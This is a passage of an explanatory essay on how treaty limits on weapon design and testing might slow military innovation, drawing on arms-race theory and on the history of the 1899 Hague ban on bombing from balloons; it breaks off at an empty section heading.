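# Treaty Limits on Weapon Design and Testing as a Way to Slow Military Innovation

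## Weapon development and the kinds of arms limit

Arms control is the branch of diplomacy in which states agree to restrict weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, such agreements may limit the development, testing, production, deployment or use of a weapon. Most well-known agreements limit the number of weapons. New START, for example, capped the number of US and Russian nuclear warheads. It expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

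A smaller group of agreements restricts the design or testing of weapons. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned launching projectiles from balloons. In 1922, five naval powers set upper limits on the design of future warships, and since 1963 several treaties have restricted nuclear test explosions. These agreements all affect weapon development, so they could all slow it, though people disagree about whether slowing it makes anyone safer.

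### From research to deployment

Developing a new weapon takes years and follows a rough order. It starts with research, in which scientists and engineers study alloys, fuels, sensors or explosives, often with no particular weapon in mind. Designers then choose a concept and set its main specifications, such as weight, range and speed. They build a prototype, an early working version of the whole weapon or of a critical part, then test it, change the design and test again. Factories produce the version that passes. Finally, the armed forces deploy it, which means placing it with units that could use it in war.

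Governments turn this order into formal stages. In the American version, which the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* describes, officials first settle on a concept, then pay for prototypes and preliminary designs, and only then commit large sums to building and testing the full system. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* states that the early prototypes are meant to reduce technical risk before anyone decides whether to start a formal programme.

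Early-stage research is hard to tie to any one weapon. Leitenberg's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 1980s study of military research, quotes the physicist Kosta Tsipis on the "building-block" principle that a major weapon often combines technologies that matured separately. The Polaris missile submarine combined a portable nuclear reactor with inertial guidance, which tracks position by measuring acceleration, and would have been hard to predict from either line of research alone. Tsipis also held that weapons more or less emerge from continuing research, without a high-level decision to create them. Leitenberg disagreed, pointing out that political leaders had ordered many major systems, including the first nuclear weapons. This matters for treaties because governments can agree not to order a weapon.

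Weapon development also continues after deployment. American military spending on research, development and testing came to $143.7 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). About 13 percent went to basic research, applied research and early technology work. The largest share, 37 percent, went to upgrading systems already in service or approved for full production. A rule against new weapons that didn't cover upgrades would not restrict that work.

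### What a test shows

Designers can calculate how a weapon should behave if their assumptions hold, but they need tests to see how all its parts work, or fail, together and to find effects that nobody thought to include in the equations. For example, vibration in flight may loosen a connector that was secure on the bench. Designers also use tests to measure values for their calculations, such as how fast a heat shield wears away at a given speed.

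In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes three kinds of test. Developmental tests give designers feedback before production begins. Operational tests show whether a weapon is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests measure how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does.

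GAO attributes delays in American weapon programmes to optimistic assumptions made at the start, although programme managers often blame testing. In GAO's account, tests reveal faults that were already there. If GAO is right, skipping a test does little to give a state a working weapon sooner. The state can still deploy the weapon, but its commanders will know less about whether it works.

The number of test flights also matters. Suppose a missile of unchanged design flies *n* times without a failure, and assume the flights are independent. At 95 percent confidence, the lowest reliability consistent with that record is the value of *r* for which *r*ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 74 percent after ten successes and about 90 percent after thirty, and it takes 59 to reach 95 percent. A country that may fly only a few missiles a year must either wait or accept more doubt about the missile's reliability,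 and after a substantial design change, part of the earlier record may no longer apply.

### Innovation tempo

Innovation tempo is how quickly usable new weapon designs follow one another. It differs from the size of an arsenal. A country that keeps fifty missiles and replaces them with a better type every five years has a faster tempo than a country that builds a thousand copies of one missile over twenty years.

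Political scientists have long drawn a similar distinction. Huntington (1987), in *Arms Races*, a reprint of a 1958 essay, defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, and said the increase could be in quantity or quality. An editor's table printed with the essay classes the land race between France and Germany from 1874 to 1894 as quantitative and the American–Soviet nuclear race as basically qualitative.

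The word "usable" excludes prototypes that don't lead to a weapon forces can use. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 American programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that some programmes on that route were ending without anything fit to field.

Tempo also differs from the time that one project takes, so a delay to one weapon is weak evidence of a slower tempo. The expected time to a first working capability averaged 10 years across 82 major American programmes in 2019 and about 12 years across 79 programmes by June 2025. A year later GAO put it at over 12. But projects overlap. If a country starts a new missile every three years and each takes twelve, a new missile still arrives every three years. A treaty that added two years to every project would delay the whole series once but leave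 the gaps between designs unchanged, unless the projects had to wait for the same engineers or test ranges.

### What a limit can restrict

Picture two countries on opposite shores of a strait, both of which build armed hovercraft. They could limit the hovercraft in five ways.

| What the limit restricts | Invented rule | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Neither country may own more than 40 hovercraft | Any improvement to the 40 |
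| Property | No hovercraft may weigh more than 60 tonnes | The number of craft, and their speed, sensors and weapons |
| Test | Neither country may fire more than four missiles a year from hovercraft in trials | Calculation, work on the ground, trials of other weapons |
| Deployment | Each country must keep its hovercraft 100 kilometres from the strait | Design, testing, production and storage |
| Use | Neither country may fire on fishing harbours from a hovercraft | Everything short of that attack |

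The cap of 40 is a quantitative limit, which restricts how many weapons of a kind a state may have. The rules on weight and trials are qualitative limits, which restrict a weapon's properties, design or testing, regardless of how many the state has. A maximum value for a property, such as the 60 tonnes, is a design ceiling. A test limit bans trials or restricts their number, size, place or manner.

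Sources differ slightly on what counts as a "qualitative" limit. Burns's historical survey, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, uses the term only for rules on weapons design, while the Council on Foreign Relations also applies it to bans on a whole type of weapon, such as chemical arms. A single agreement can contain both qualitative and quantitative limits, as the naval treaty of 1922 did.

Each kind of limit acts at a different stage. A design ceiling constrains engineers before they build anything, and a test limit constrains them once they have a prototype. A numerical cap takes effect in production, after the design work is over, and can even encourage more design work. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in outline at Vladivostok in 1974 to cap their strategic weapons, the Pentagon argued that the accord "re-enforces our need for technological progress", in a passage quoted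 by Leitenberg. The Pentagon was defending its budget, so the passage is evidence of how officials used the cap but doesn't establish that the cap caused the research.

Limits on deployment or use do not forbid designing a weapon, but they might remove the reason to do so, since few governments will pay for a weapon they are not allowed to station anywhere. Some supporters of the treaty that kept nuclear weapons off the seabed made this argument in advance. Leitenberg was doubtful, because an American study in 1964 had already judged missiles on the ocean floor impractical. States readily give up weapons they do not want, so the absence of such a weapon is little evidence that the ban was effective.

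Timing affects which limits states will accept. In a study that Leitenberg summarises, Makins looked at cases including missile defences, cruise missiles and multiple-warhead missiles, and found two "windows" for limits in the life of a typical weapon. The first opens when development has gone far enough for both sides to understand the weapon's implications, and closes when only one of them is ready to produce it. A ban on the technology is most feasible during this window. The second opens when both sides have mastered the technology but have not finished deploying it. By that point their armed forces want the weapon, so fairly generous numerical caps are more likely. Multiple-warhead missiles passed through the first window very quickly, while missile defences, which ran into technical trouble, stayed in it for years.

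### Treaties, declarations and moratoria

The legal form of a limit determines how firmly it binds states. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty, in the general sense, as a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is governed by international law and intended to be binding. A convention, protocol or agreement may be a treaty in this sense, whatever its title.

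"Declaration" is a more ambiguous term. Governments often use it to show that they are stating an aim without taking on a legal duty, but some declarations are as binding as treaties. The 1984 joint declaration in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong was a treaty. A declaration by one government can also bind that government, as Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal did. Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, which can be hard to establish, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

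A moratorium is a pause that one state declares alone or several declare together. Many moratoria are temporary or depend on what other states do. A moratorium is usually not a binding treaty, so a government can start or end one quickly.

A treaty takes longer, because most important ones are signed, then ratified, and only then enter into force. When a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by the terms, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound by ratifying, and the interval before ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. When the treaty enters into force, it starts to bind the states that have consented. The text normally sets the condition for entry into force, often a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes the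 consent of particular states as well.

That last sort of condition can hold up a popular treaty indefinitely. Suppose ninety countries sign a ban on armed hovercraft and eighty ratify it, but its terms require ratification by all six countries that build them. If one of the six refuses, the ban does not enter into force for any country, although the parties may agree to apply some of it provisionally. Even a treaty in force has no police to enforce it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Syria, whose government joined the ban on chemical weapons and kept using them through years of sanctions and some military strikes.

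### National technical means

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other sensors, used to monitor another state without entering its territory. The phrase appeared in the two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that the two governments chose to verify these agreements with their own equipment and without on-site inspections. According to the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, they were the first agreements to protect monitoring satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to deliberately conceal things to defeat them. However, the interim agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, did not require either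 country to change its existing construction practices, so a yard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. These sensors are good at detecting large events in the open, such as the flight of a long-range missile or a big nuclear explosion, but they reveal little about an experiment inside a building and nothing about a calculation.

### Five questions about any limit

An analysis of a limit on design or testing starts by establishing which weapon and which property or kind of trial it restricted, for which states and for how long. These details matter because a ceiling on weight and a ceiling on gun size can push designers in quite different directions.

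When a treaty restricts one weapon, engineers and money may move from it to an unrestricted weapon, which can turn out to be equally or more dangerous.

A rule that formally applies equally to all states can favour whichever is ahead when it takes effect, because it stops the others from catching up. Makins found that states normally refuse a ban that would shut them out of a technology a rival is about to deploy.

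If the other parties to a treaty cannot detect a breach, a government that appears to comply may be cheating, and even an honest government has reason to keep a forbidden project ready in case its rival has one.

The last question, what happened to the pace of new designs, is the hardest to answer because no one can observe what would have happened without the limit. Shrinking budgets, stalled technologies and wars can also change the pace, independently of any treaty. The best available evidence is usually narrower, such as a design that engineers had ready and then dropped, a test series that stopped on a known date, or a similar weapon outside the limit that kept improving while the restricted one did not.

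## Why limiting designs or tests might slow an arms race

The expectation that a test limit will slow an arms race rests on five premises:

1. A new weapon needs trials before armed forces can rely on it.
2. Governments can agree to restrict those trials and keep to the agreement.
3. Restricting trials makes development take longer.
4. Money and engineers do not simply move to another weapon that is just as useful.
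5. A slower race is safer.

If any of the first four assumptions is false, the limit does little to slow innovation. If only the last is false, the limit slows innovation but leaves both countries no better off, and perhaps worse off. Design ceilings depend on fewer assumptions, because a ceiling rules out some designs whether or not anyone would have tested them. Ceilings still require governments to comply and not shift their effort to unrestricted work, and they are only worth having if a slower race is safer.

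### The need for trials

A ban on testing should at least make a new weapon less reliable. During the Cold War, some opponents of testing went further and claimed that neither multiple-warhead missiles nor cruise missiles would have become operational without tests. Westbrook (1987) reports this claim in *Arms Control*, a paper for the US Air Force's staff college. Westbrook thought it had some validity but offered no test records to support it.

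A missile with a new engine and guidance system needs flight tests, but an upgrade may not need any trial that an outsider would recognise. Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, describes a Soviet worry from the negotiations for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe that NATO might take an armoured vehicle at the top of its permitted weight range, add explosive armour and a bigger gun, and end up with what was really a new tank. An army could test the armour and the gun separately, on ranges it already uses. Upgrades take the largest share of American development money, so a test limit may leave much weapons innovation unrestricted.

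### Whether governments can restrict trials

In the mid-1970s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned a study of qualitative limits on non-nuclear weapons. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, proposed four conditions that a workable limit must meet:

- The restricted item or activity is distinctive enough that nothing outside the limit can do the same job.
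- Governments can control it, so that others can hold them responsible for it.
- An outsider can discover violations reliably and in time.
- The other parties can enforce the agreement, or at least respond before a violation harms them.

They then examined each stage of a weapon's life, from the first spending decision to export, to see where a limit could meet these conditions. They judged research a poor place for one, because outsiders can hardly verify what happens in a laboratory before anyone has a particular weapon in mind. Military budgets were also a poor choice, because governments account for spending in different ways and can hide it, and no one can be sure which weapons a spending cap will hold back.

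Limits on testing looked more promising, at least for some weapons. A large missile needs a test range so big that other countries can observe the tests with their own sensors, so Gessert and Cover thought a yearly quota of firings in specified areas was feasible, though not for smaller weapons such as machine guns. They concluded that the early test stage is the first point at which it is feasible to limit a major breakthrough. They thought limits on production and exports were more promising for ordinary improvements.

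Krause reached a similar view fifteen years later. He considered it virtually impossible to restrict what scientists research or how much a government spends on it, but thought states could restrict tests of prototypes and components, much as a complete ban on nuclear tests would. Both works assessed proposals, so their agreement shows that a quota is plausible but not that it would work in practice. Outsiders can also detect forbidden tests much more easily for some weapons than for others.

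Even if a limit is easy to monitor, governments may not want it. Gessert and Cover noticed that governments that accepted caps on weapon numbers often promised their domestic critics that they would maintain or even increase research. They also expected that once a smaller weapon reached the testing stage, the pressure to finish testing it would be irresistible.

Governments may find a test limit easier to accept on weapons meant for deterrence than on weapons meant for fighting. If a country keeps nuclear missiles so that it can devastate any attacker, small improvements to either side's missiles matter little, provided enough of its own would survive the attack. A slightly better gun, however, can decide a tank battle, so two nuclear powers could give up some missile tests at less risk than two armies could give up tests of anti-tank weapons. This argument is weaker if either government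 plans to fight a nuclear war by destroying the other's missiles, because small gains in accuracy then matter a lot.

### How a test quota affects development time

Suppose a missile design needs *k* test flights before the armed forces will accept it, and a treaty allows each country *q* flights a year. Development then takes at least *k*/*q* years, however fast the design work goes. For illustration, if a design needs 20 tests and the quota is 6 a year, the minimum is about 3.3 years.

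A test quota slows a country only if the country would otherwise test faster than the quota allows. Suppose a weapon needs 20 test flights and a treaty allows six a year. If engineers need three months after each flight to study the results and change the design, they can fly only four times a year, and the tests take five years with or without the treaty. If they need only three weeks, they could finish in about 14 months without a treaty, but the quota makes the tests take about 3.3 years. A quota therefore has more effect as the rest of development speeds up, whether through more engineers, better computers or AI.

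A quota for the whole country can also reduce how often it finishes new designs, which a delay to one project might not do. If each design needs 20 test flights and all missile projects share six a year, the country can finish at most one design every 3.3 years on average, however many projects it runs at once. A quota of six flights a year for each design would not have this effect, because the government could start more projects. Routine checks also use up the national quota. If the armed forces spend two flights a year on missiles already in service, four remain for a new design, which then takes five years.

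The wording of the treaty also affects how long testing takes, since the formula assumes that flights are spread evenly. Under a quota for each calendar year, a country could fly six times in December, six times in each of the next two years, and twice more in January, completing all 20 flights in little more than two years.

The most serious weakness is that *k*, the number of test flights needed, can fall. If better calculation reduces it from 20 to 5, a quota of six flights a year imposes a minimum delay of only 10 months. To restore the original delay, the parties would have to cut the quota to one and a half flights a year.

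A government can also reduce *k* by accepting more doubt. At 95 percent confidence, 20 flights without a failure show that a missile is at least 86 percent reliable, while 5 show only that it is at least 55 percent reliable. Whether 5 flights are enough depends on how much commanders trust the calculations that replaced the other 15, which a treaty cannot control.

### Where the effort goes instead

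Huntington argued in 1958 that arms agreements seldom disarm anyone and instead shift the competition away from the restricted weapons. In his view, countries respond to caps on numbers by putting more effort into design, and to limits on design by building more weapons. He thought a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if the United States and the Soviet Union responded by building more aircraft and bases. He also cited the Hague conference of 1899, where Russia proposed a five-year ban on increasing military budgets. The Germans objected that Russia could still build railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than extra Russian soldiers.

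*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) draws a similar lesson from the 1922 naval treaty, after which competition moved from battleships and aircraft carriers to smaller ships.

These examples show that governments shift their effort to other weapons, but not that they lose nothing by doing so. A government usually spends first on the weapon it wants most, so a limit on that weapon leaves it with a second choice that costs more or does less. Switching also takes time, because missile engineers can't immediately start designing submarines. The replacement is unlikely to be exactly as good, though the loss may be small and the replacement may threaten the rival more than the first choice did.

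Negotiators can block some of the ways governments might redirect effort to unrestricted weapons. Gessert and Cover held that any qualitative limit implies a quantitative one, since a ban on an improvement is a cap of zero on weapons that have it. In Huntington's example, the two governments could have combined a missile ban with a cap on bombers. But Huntington also observed that narrow agreements have the best chance of success, because each government can foresee how they will affect the balance of power. Each weapon that negotiators add makes an agreement's effects harder to foresee and the agreement harder to reach.

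### Whether a slower race is safer

Huntington's main objection was that fast innovation may keep the peace. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon, which the side with more resources and determination eventually wins, and a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. A new weapon makes the old stock less valuable, so the country that was behind gets another chance. Rivals also tend to invent the same things at about the same time. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and its first hydrogen weapon only ten months after the American one. Innovation therefore tends to keep the two sides roughly equal, and Huntington thought this made war less likely. If a treaty stopped innovation, the two sides would compete in numbers until one began to fall behind, and that side might attack while it still could.

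He also argued that a race in numbers takes more and more money and men from civilian life, and that governments stir up hostility towards the enemy to keep the public willing to pay. A race in quality mostly replaces old weapons with new ones. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads, warships with iron armour, were replacing wooden ships.

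Later prices make Huntington's argument less reassuring. Krause reports that an American M-1 tank cost three times as much as the earlier M-60 after adjusting for inflation, and cites an estimate that the real cost of each weapon rose by about 5 percent a year. At that rate the price doubles in about 14 years. A government can keep its budget flat by buying fewer weapons, as Huntington's argument allows, but if it keeps doing so, its army will eventually be too small to be useful.

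The table that the Federation of American Scientists printed with Huntington's essay in 1987 gives his view some support. It lists twelve completed arms races between 1840 and 1941. Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with only one of the six that had at least some qualitative element. This is weak evidence, though. Four of the five wars are the Second World War, counted once for each pair of rivals. The labels come from Charles Fairbanks and other scholars, and Huntington did not assign them explicitly. A comment printed with the essay also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, because a government that expects to fight soon buys more of the weapons it already has, while one that expects years of peace can take on long research projects.

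Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, replied to Huntington in the same issue. He wrote that the real danger was a nuclear war that nobody wanted, and that this danger was the same whichever side was ahead. Another comment in the issue stressed how little warning each side would have of a missile attack.

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) used a mathematical model of a missile war between two nuclear states. They found that a race to arm or disarm can lead to peace or to war, depending on the weapons each side has at the start and at the end. They also found that a qualitative race can promote crisis instability, in which each side has a reason to strike first when tension is high.

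A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Two countries have 100 missiles each, and each can deter an attack only if at least 30 of its missiles would survive to retaliate. If an attacking missile has a 40 percent chance of destroying a missile on the ground, an attack with all 100 leaves about 60, so deterrence holds. Now both countries improve their accuracy until the chance is 90 percent, and an attack leaves about 10. Both know that whichever fires first would escape serious retaliation, even though they are still equally armed.

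If this is right, equality alone does not make a qualitative race safe. A slower race isn't always safer either, because some innovations have the opposite effect. If engineers made the missiles harder to find, for example, more of them would survive an attack. In this case, a test limit would help if it blocked better accuracy but do harm if it blocked better concealment.

We can't tell from formal models which of these effects is more common. In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), Thomas Mayer objected that the Intriligator–Brito results depended on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and about nuclear war itself. When he changed the assumptions, he sometimes reached different conclusions. Intriligator and Brito replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986) that a theoretical model's results of course depend entirely on its assumptions.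 Their model shows that a qualitative race could make war more likely, but not how often it does.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser tries to separate dangerous arms races from harmless ones by asking whether building up arms is the best way for a state to protect itself. If its circumstances require more arms, arming is its best policy even at some risk of war. A race becomes dangerous when a state arms in a way that doesn't suit its circumstances. By this standard, a test limit helps if it restrains a needless build-up but does harm if it stops a state from answering a real threat.

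Gessert and Cover agreed with Huntington about the superpowers, with reservations. They judged that competition to improve non-nuclear weapons made the overall balance between the United States and the Soviet Union more stable, because each side kept responding to the other's improvements and no single weapon had much effect. Individual weapons could still force the other side into expensive responses, so Gessert and Cover expected the most distinctive benefit of qualitative limits to be saving money. In the Middle East, where countries mostly imported their weapons, they thought better weapons made the balance less stable.

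A slower race may also give diplomats more time. A test quota could keep a weapon longer in Makins's first window, the stage when a ban is most feasible. The benefit would depend only on whether governments used the time, not on whether innovation is dangerous in general.

### Freezes and the side that is ahead

A freeze can make both sides safer and still favour one of them. Huntington pointed out that the stronger side in an arms race often proposes a "holiday" during which neither side adds weapons. Between 1912 and 1914 Winston Churchill repeatedly suggested that Britain and Germany pause their warship building. Britain had the larger navy, and the Germans saw no advantage in a pause. The Soviet Union said the American plan for nuclear disarmament after the Second World War was meant to stop the Soviets from developing their own bomb. Huntington concluded that most disarmament proposals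 are part of the arms race, with states trying to negotiate a balance they would otherwise have to achieve by building weapons.

The kind of limit determines which side gains. A ban on new designs favours the country that has more of the old ones. In 1852 Britain had 73 large sailing warships and France had 45. France later began building ironclads, and by May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction, while Britain had 7. Britain regained its lead by 1866, but if iron armour had been banned in 1857, it would not have had to compete in ironclads.

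An equal test quota favours the country that needs fewer tests. Suppose one country has decades of flight data and needs only 5 tests for a new missile, while a newcomer needs 20. Under a quota of six tests a year, the first country would need at least 10 months and the newcomer more than three years.

The leading country may also refuse a limit, because it would give up the chance to extend its lead. Krause thought the United States was unlikely to restrict production of weapons such as stealth aircraft, which kept it superior outside Europe. For the same reason, Gessert and Cover found it unclear whether a limit would serve American interests. They thought a limit would be easier to justify if the American lead was likely to disappear anyway. But that is also when a rival has the most reason to keep competing, because it expects to catch up.

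*The Purposes of Arms Control* identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes of arms control. A state seeking advantage can ask for stricter limits on its rival, or it can propose equal limits on a technology that would help the rival more. According to the article, if some states are more likely than others to start wars, an agreement that keeps them weaker may help to prevent one. The article also argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, so an agreement that one state seeks for advantage may still be useful to the other.

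Péczeli also sees arms control as a form of competition, in which great powers have often tried to make their advantages permanent. For new technologies such as AI and cyber weapons, she would mostly leave development alone and restrict the most dangerous uses. States could promise, for example, not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. Her reasons are that many of these technologies have civilian uses, inspectors can't count them or spot them by satellite, and the great powers are investing heavily in them. This reasoning applies less well to missiles, and Péczeli suggests that a treaty could cap the number of hypersonic gliders, manoeuvrable weapons that rockets launch at very high speed.

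Péczeli also observes that arms agreements often record decisions states have already made. Such an agreement slows nothing at first, but she thinks it can still be worthwhile because it may discourage other countries from developing the weapon it covers.

Governments that are ahead in different fields have more room to bargain. A country that would otherwise reject a freeze on a weapon in which it is behind might accept one if its rival also agreed to a freeze where the rival is behind. Péczeli notes that Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces quickly, while the United States leads in making advanced computer chips. Gessert and Cover suggested in 1976 that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact give up some tanks in return for limits on NATO nuclear weapons kept ready for rapid use.

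## The five-year ban on bombing from balloons, 1899 to 1914

In August 1898 the Russian government called for an international conference on the rising cost of armaments. According to *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908), the idea came up while Russian ministers were looking for a way to avoid replacing old artillery with an expensive new kind. In January 1899 Russia sent out a list of proposals, reprinted in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (Scott, 1915). Russia wanted to freeze military budgets and ban new firearms, stronger explosives, torpedo-carrying submarines and the building of warships with rams. It also wanted to forbid the discharge of "any kind of projectile or explosive from balloons or by similar means".

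Delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague that May. They rejected or postponed most of the Russian proposals on weapons, but banned bullets that expand in the body, shells designed to spread poisonous gas, and bombing from balloons. Only the balloon ban had an expiry date.

### Why the ban lasted five years

An ordinary balloon of the 1890s drifted wherever the wind took it, so it was nearly useless as a bomber. Armies had used balloons for observation since the 1790s. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, the French sent 64 balloons out of the city with passengers and dispatches, but none got back in. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found only a handful of attempts at bombing. In 1849, Austrian troops besieging Venice launched small balloons loaded with explosives, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Royse found no record of even a trial in the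 decades just before the conference.

A committee of military delegates voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban on bombing from balloons. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands warned that chemists might soon supply gas bombs to drop on troops who could not defend themselves. General Mounier of France worried about civilians.

William Crozier, a US Army captain, had voted for the permanent ban, but a week later he asked the delegates to limit it to five years, in a speech that Hull quotes at length. He agreed that the balloons of the day deserved a ban, because their crews could not steer them and any explosives they dropped would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that the delegates were about to permanently ban a weapon that nobody had any experience of. A steerable balloon might reach the critical point of a battle and decide it there,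 which would shorten the war and spare everyone away from that point. If improved balloons proved as indiscriminate as the old ones, governments would still have time to extend the ban.

The French and British delegates supported him. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia tried and failed to get ten years, and on 21 July the conference unanimously adopted five. Frederick Holls, another American delegate, wrote in *The Peace Conference at The Hague* that the time limit "preserves liberty of action" in case inventors made progress.

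Royse suspected that Crozier had a more specific reason. The US Army had put $50,000 into Samuel Langley's attempt to build an aeroplane that could carry a person, and one of Langley's unmanned models had already flown more than half a mile. Crozier spoke only of balloons, so Royse's explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one.

Royse also thought Russia wanted to deny its rivals a weapon that it could not build itself. The Russian government had ordered a steerable airship from a French firm in 1886 but refused to accept it. In the 1890s the inventor David Schwartz built an aluminium airship in St Petersburg, which failed while his crew was inflating it. Schwartz then moved to Germany and designed another, which flew briefly in 1897. Churchill's proposals for a naval holiday came from the country with the larger fleet, but if Royse is right, a country that is behind can also have good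 reason to propose a ban.

### What the declaration covered

In the declaration, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints as *Declaration (IV,1)*, the parties agreed to prohibit for five years "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons", or launching them "by other new methods of a similar nature". The second phrase turned out to matter more, because it covered steerable airships and aeroplanes. The word "new" excluded ordinary artillery. Colonel von Schwarzhoff of Germany had insisted that the ban cover only methods not yet invented.

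The ban applied only in a war between parties to the declaration. If a state outside it joined either side, all the countries in that war were free to bomb from the air. This was a serious gap because Britain did not sign, so any European war it entered would have freed the other countries in it from the ban.

The declaration restricted only wartime use. It did not limit the design, production or testing of aircraft or bombs, so a party could spend the whole five years practising bombing over its own territory.

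The Netherlands keeps the official record of the parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows that the ban took effect on 4 September 1900 and ended for all parties on 4 September 1905, regardless of when each had joined. China ratified it in November 1904, so it was bound for less than ten months. General George Davis, who prepared a confidential brief for the American delegates in 1907, wrongly put the end date at July 1904, five years after the signing.

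Russia and Japan fought the one large war between parties to the declaration during those five years. Both had ratified it before the war began in 1904, and they made peace in the month it expired. Davis's *Working Memoranda* records that the Japanese used balloons at the battle of Liaoyang, but only for reconnaissance and communication. Davis found no evidence that any modern government had ever seriously proposed to bomb from balloons. Both sides kept to the ban, but there is no sign that it prevented anything either of them wanted to do.

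### The renewal of 1907

The ban had lapsed by the time a second conference opened at The Hague in June 1907. In October 1904, while the ban was still in force, the United States had proposed a new conference, but the Russo-Japanese War and a 1906 meeting of the American republics delayed it. At the conference, Belgium proposed another five-year ban. Its delegate, van den Heuvel, urged governments to renew the ban and so refute the charge that they had accepted it in 1899 only because it had no military importance.

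Britain, which had stayed out of the first ban, supported the second and proposed that it last until the close of a third peace conference. The delegates adopted this version by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. France, Germany and Russia voted against it and Japan abstained. None of these four countries signed it, nor did Italy. Austria-Hungary signed it but never ratified it. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it.

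Among the governments that stayed out, France argued that the existing rules for war on land were enough. Germany had been willing to accept a ban if every other country did, and Hull thought French opposition probably decided Germany's vote. Japan said it saw little use in binding itself towards some countries when it would have to keep studying air warfare because of the others.

Russia and Italy had proposed rules about targets. Russia wanted to protect unfortified towns permanently. Italy would have allowed bombing from steerable airships with military crews, subject to the same restrictions as bombardment by land or sea. Both withdrew their proposals after the conference accepted a French amendment to the rules of land warfare. The amendment added the words "by whatever means" to the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns, so that it would cover attacks from the air. Countries that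 accepted only this rule could still bomb armies and defended cities.

Aircraft had also improved since 1899. During the conference, news reached The Hague that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour and that a French one, *La Patrie*, had manoeuvred at a military review. The French prime minister and war minister flew over Paris in *La Patrie* for two hours and decided to attach airships to the forts on the German frontier. Schindler and Toman conclude that such progress made the great powers more cautious about a ban, in a note reprinted in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*.

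### Aircraft development from 1899 to 1911

*The Unfriendly Skies* (Worthington 2003) and *The Military Dirigible* give dates for several of the main steps in aviation. The table lists these steps and the French review of 1907 alongside the history of the ban.

| Year | The ban | Airships and aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Delegates adopt it in July | The Lebaudy brothers, French sugar refiners, begin work on airships |
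| 1902–03 | In force | The Lebaudys launch their first airship (1902), and the Wright brothers fly an aeroplane (1903) |
| 1905 | It expires in September | |
| 1907 | Delegates renew it, without most of the great powers | *La Patrie* takes part in a French military review |
| 1908–09 | The renewed ban takes effect in November 1909 | The US War Department orders an aeroplane from the Wrights (1908), and France starts regular training for military pilots (1909) |
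| 1911 | It does not bind Italy | Italian pilots drop bombs in Libya |

French and American inventors made two of the main advances while the ban was in force. Armies were slow to buy the results, and the Wrights made the US government three unsuccessful offers before it ordered an aeroplane. The ban probably did not cause this reluctance, because governments had shown it before the ban existed. The French war ministry stopped funding Clément Ader's steam-powered aeroplane after watching a trial in 1897, and the German government had declined to finance Count Zeppelin's airship. Officials doubted that the machines would work. Airships were also useful for reconnaissance, which the ban allowed, so an army had a reason to develop them even if it expected to comply.

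Italy invaded Ottoman Libya in the autumn of 1911. On 1 November an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped small bombs by hand from his aeroplane on Ottoman positions near Tripoli. Historians usually count this as the first bombing raid by aeroplane. Italy had ratified the ban in 1900, when no country had an aircraft that was practical for bombing. By 1911 that ban had lapsed, and Italy had not joined its replacement.

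Italian airships were soon dropping bombs too. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes a March 1912 newspaper dispatch about a bomb that fell in a street in Zanzur, killing four civilians and wounding ten more. The comment does not confirm the report. If it was true, the steerable balloon had not yet become the precise weapon that Crozier hoped for. The comment concludes that neither country was breaking the balloon declaration, because Italy had not joined it and it did not bind Turkey in a war with a non-party. But both countries had signed the rule protecting undefended towns.

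### Whether the expiry date was at fault

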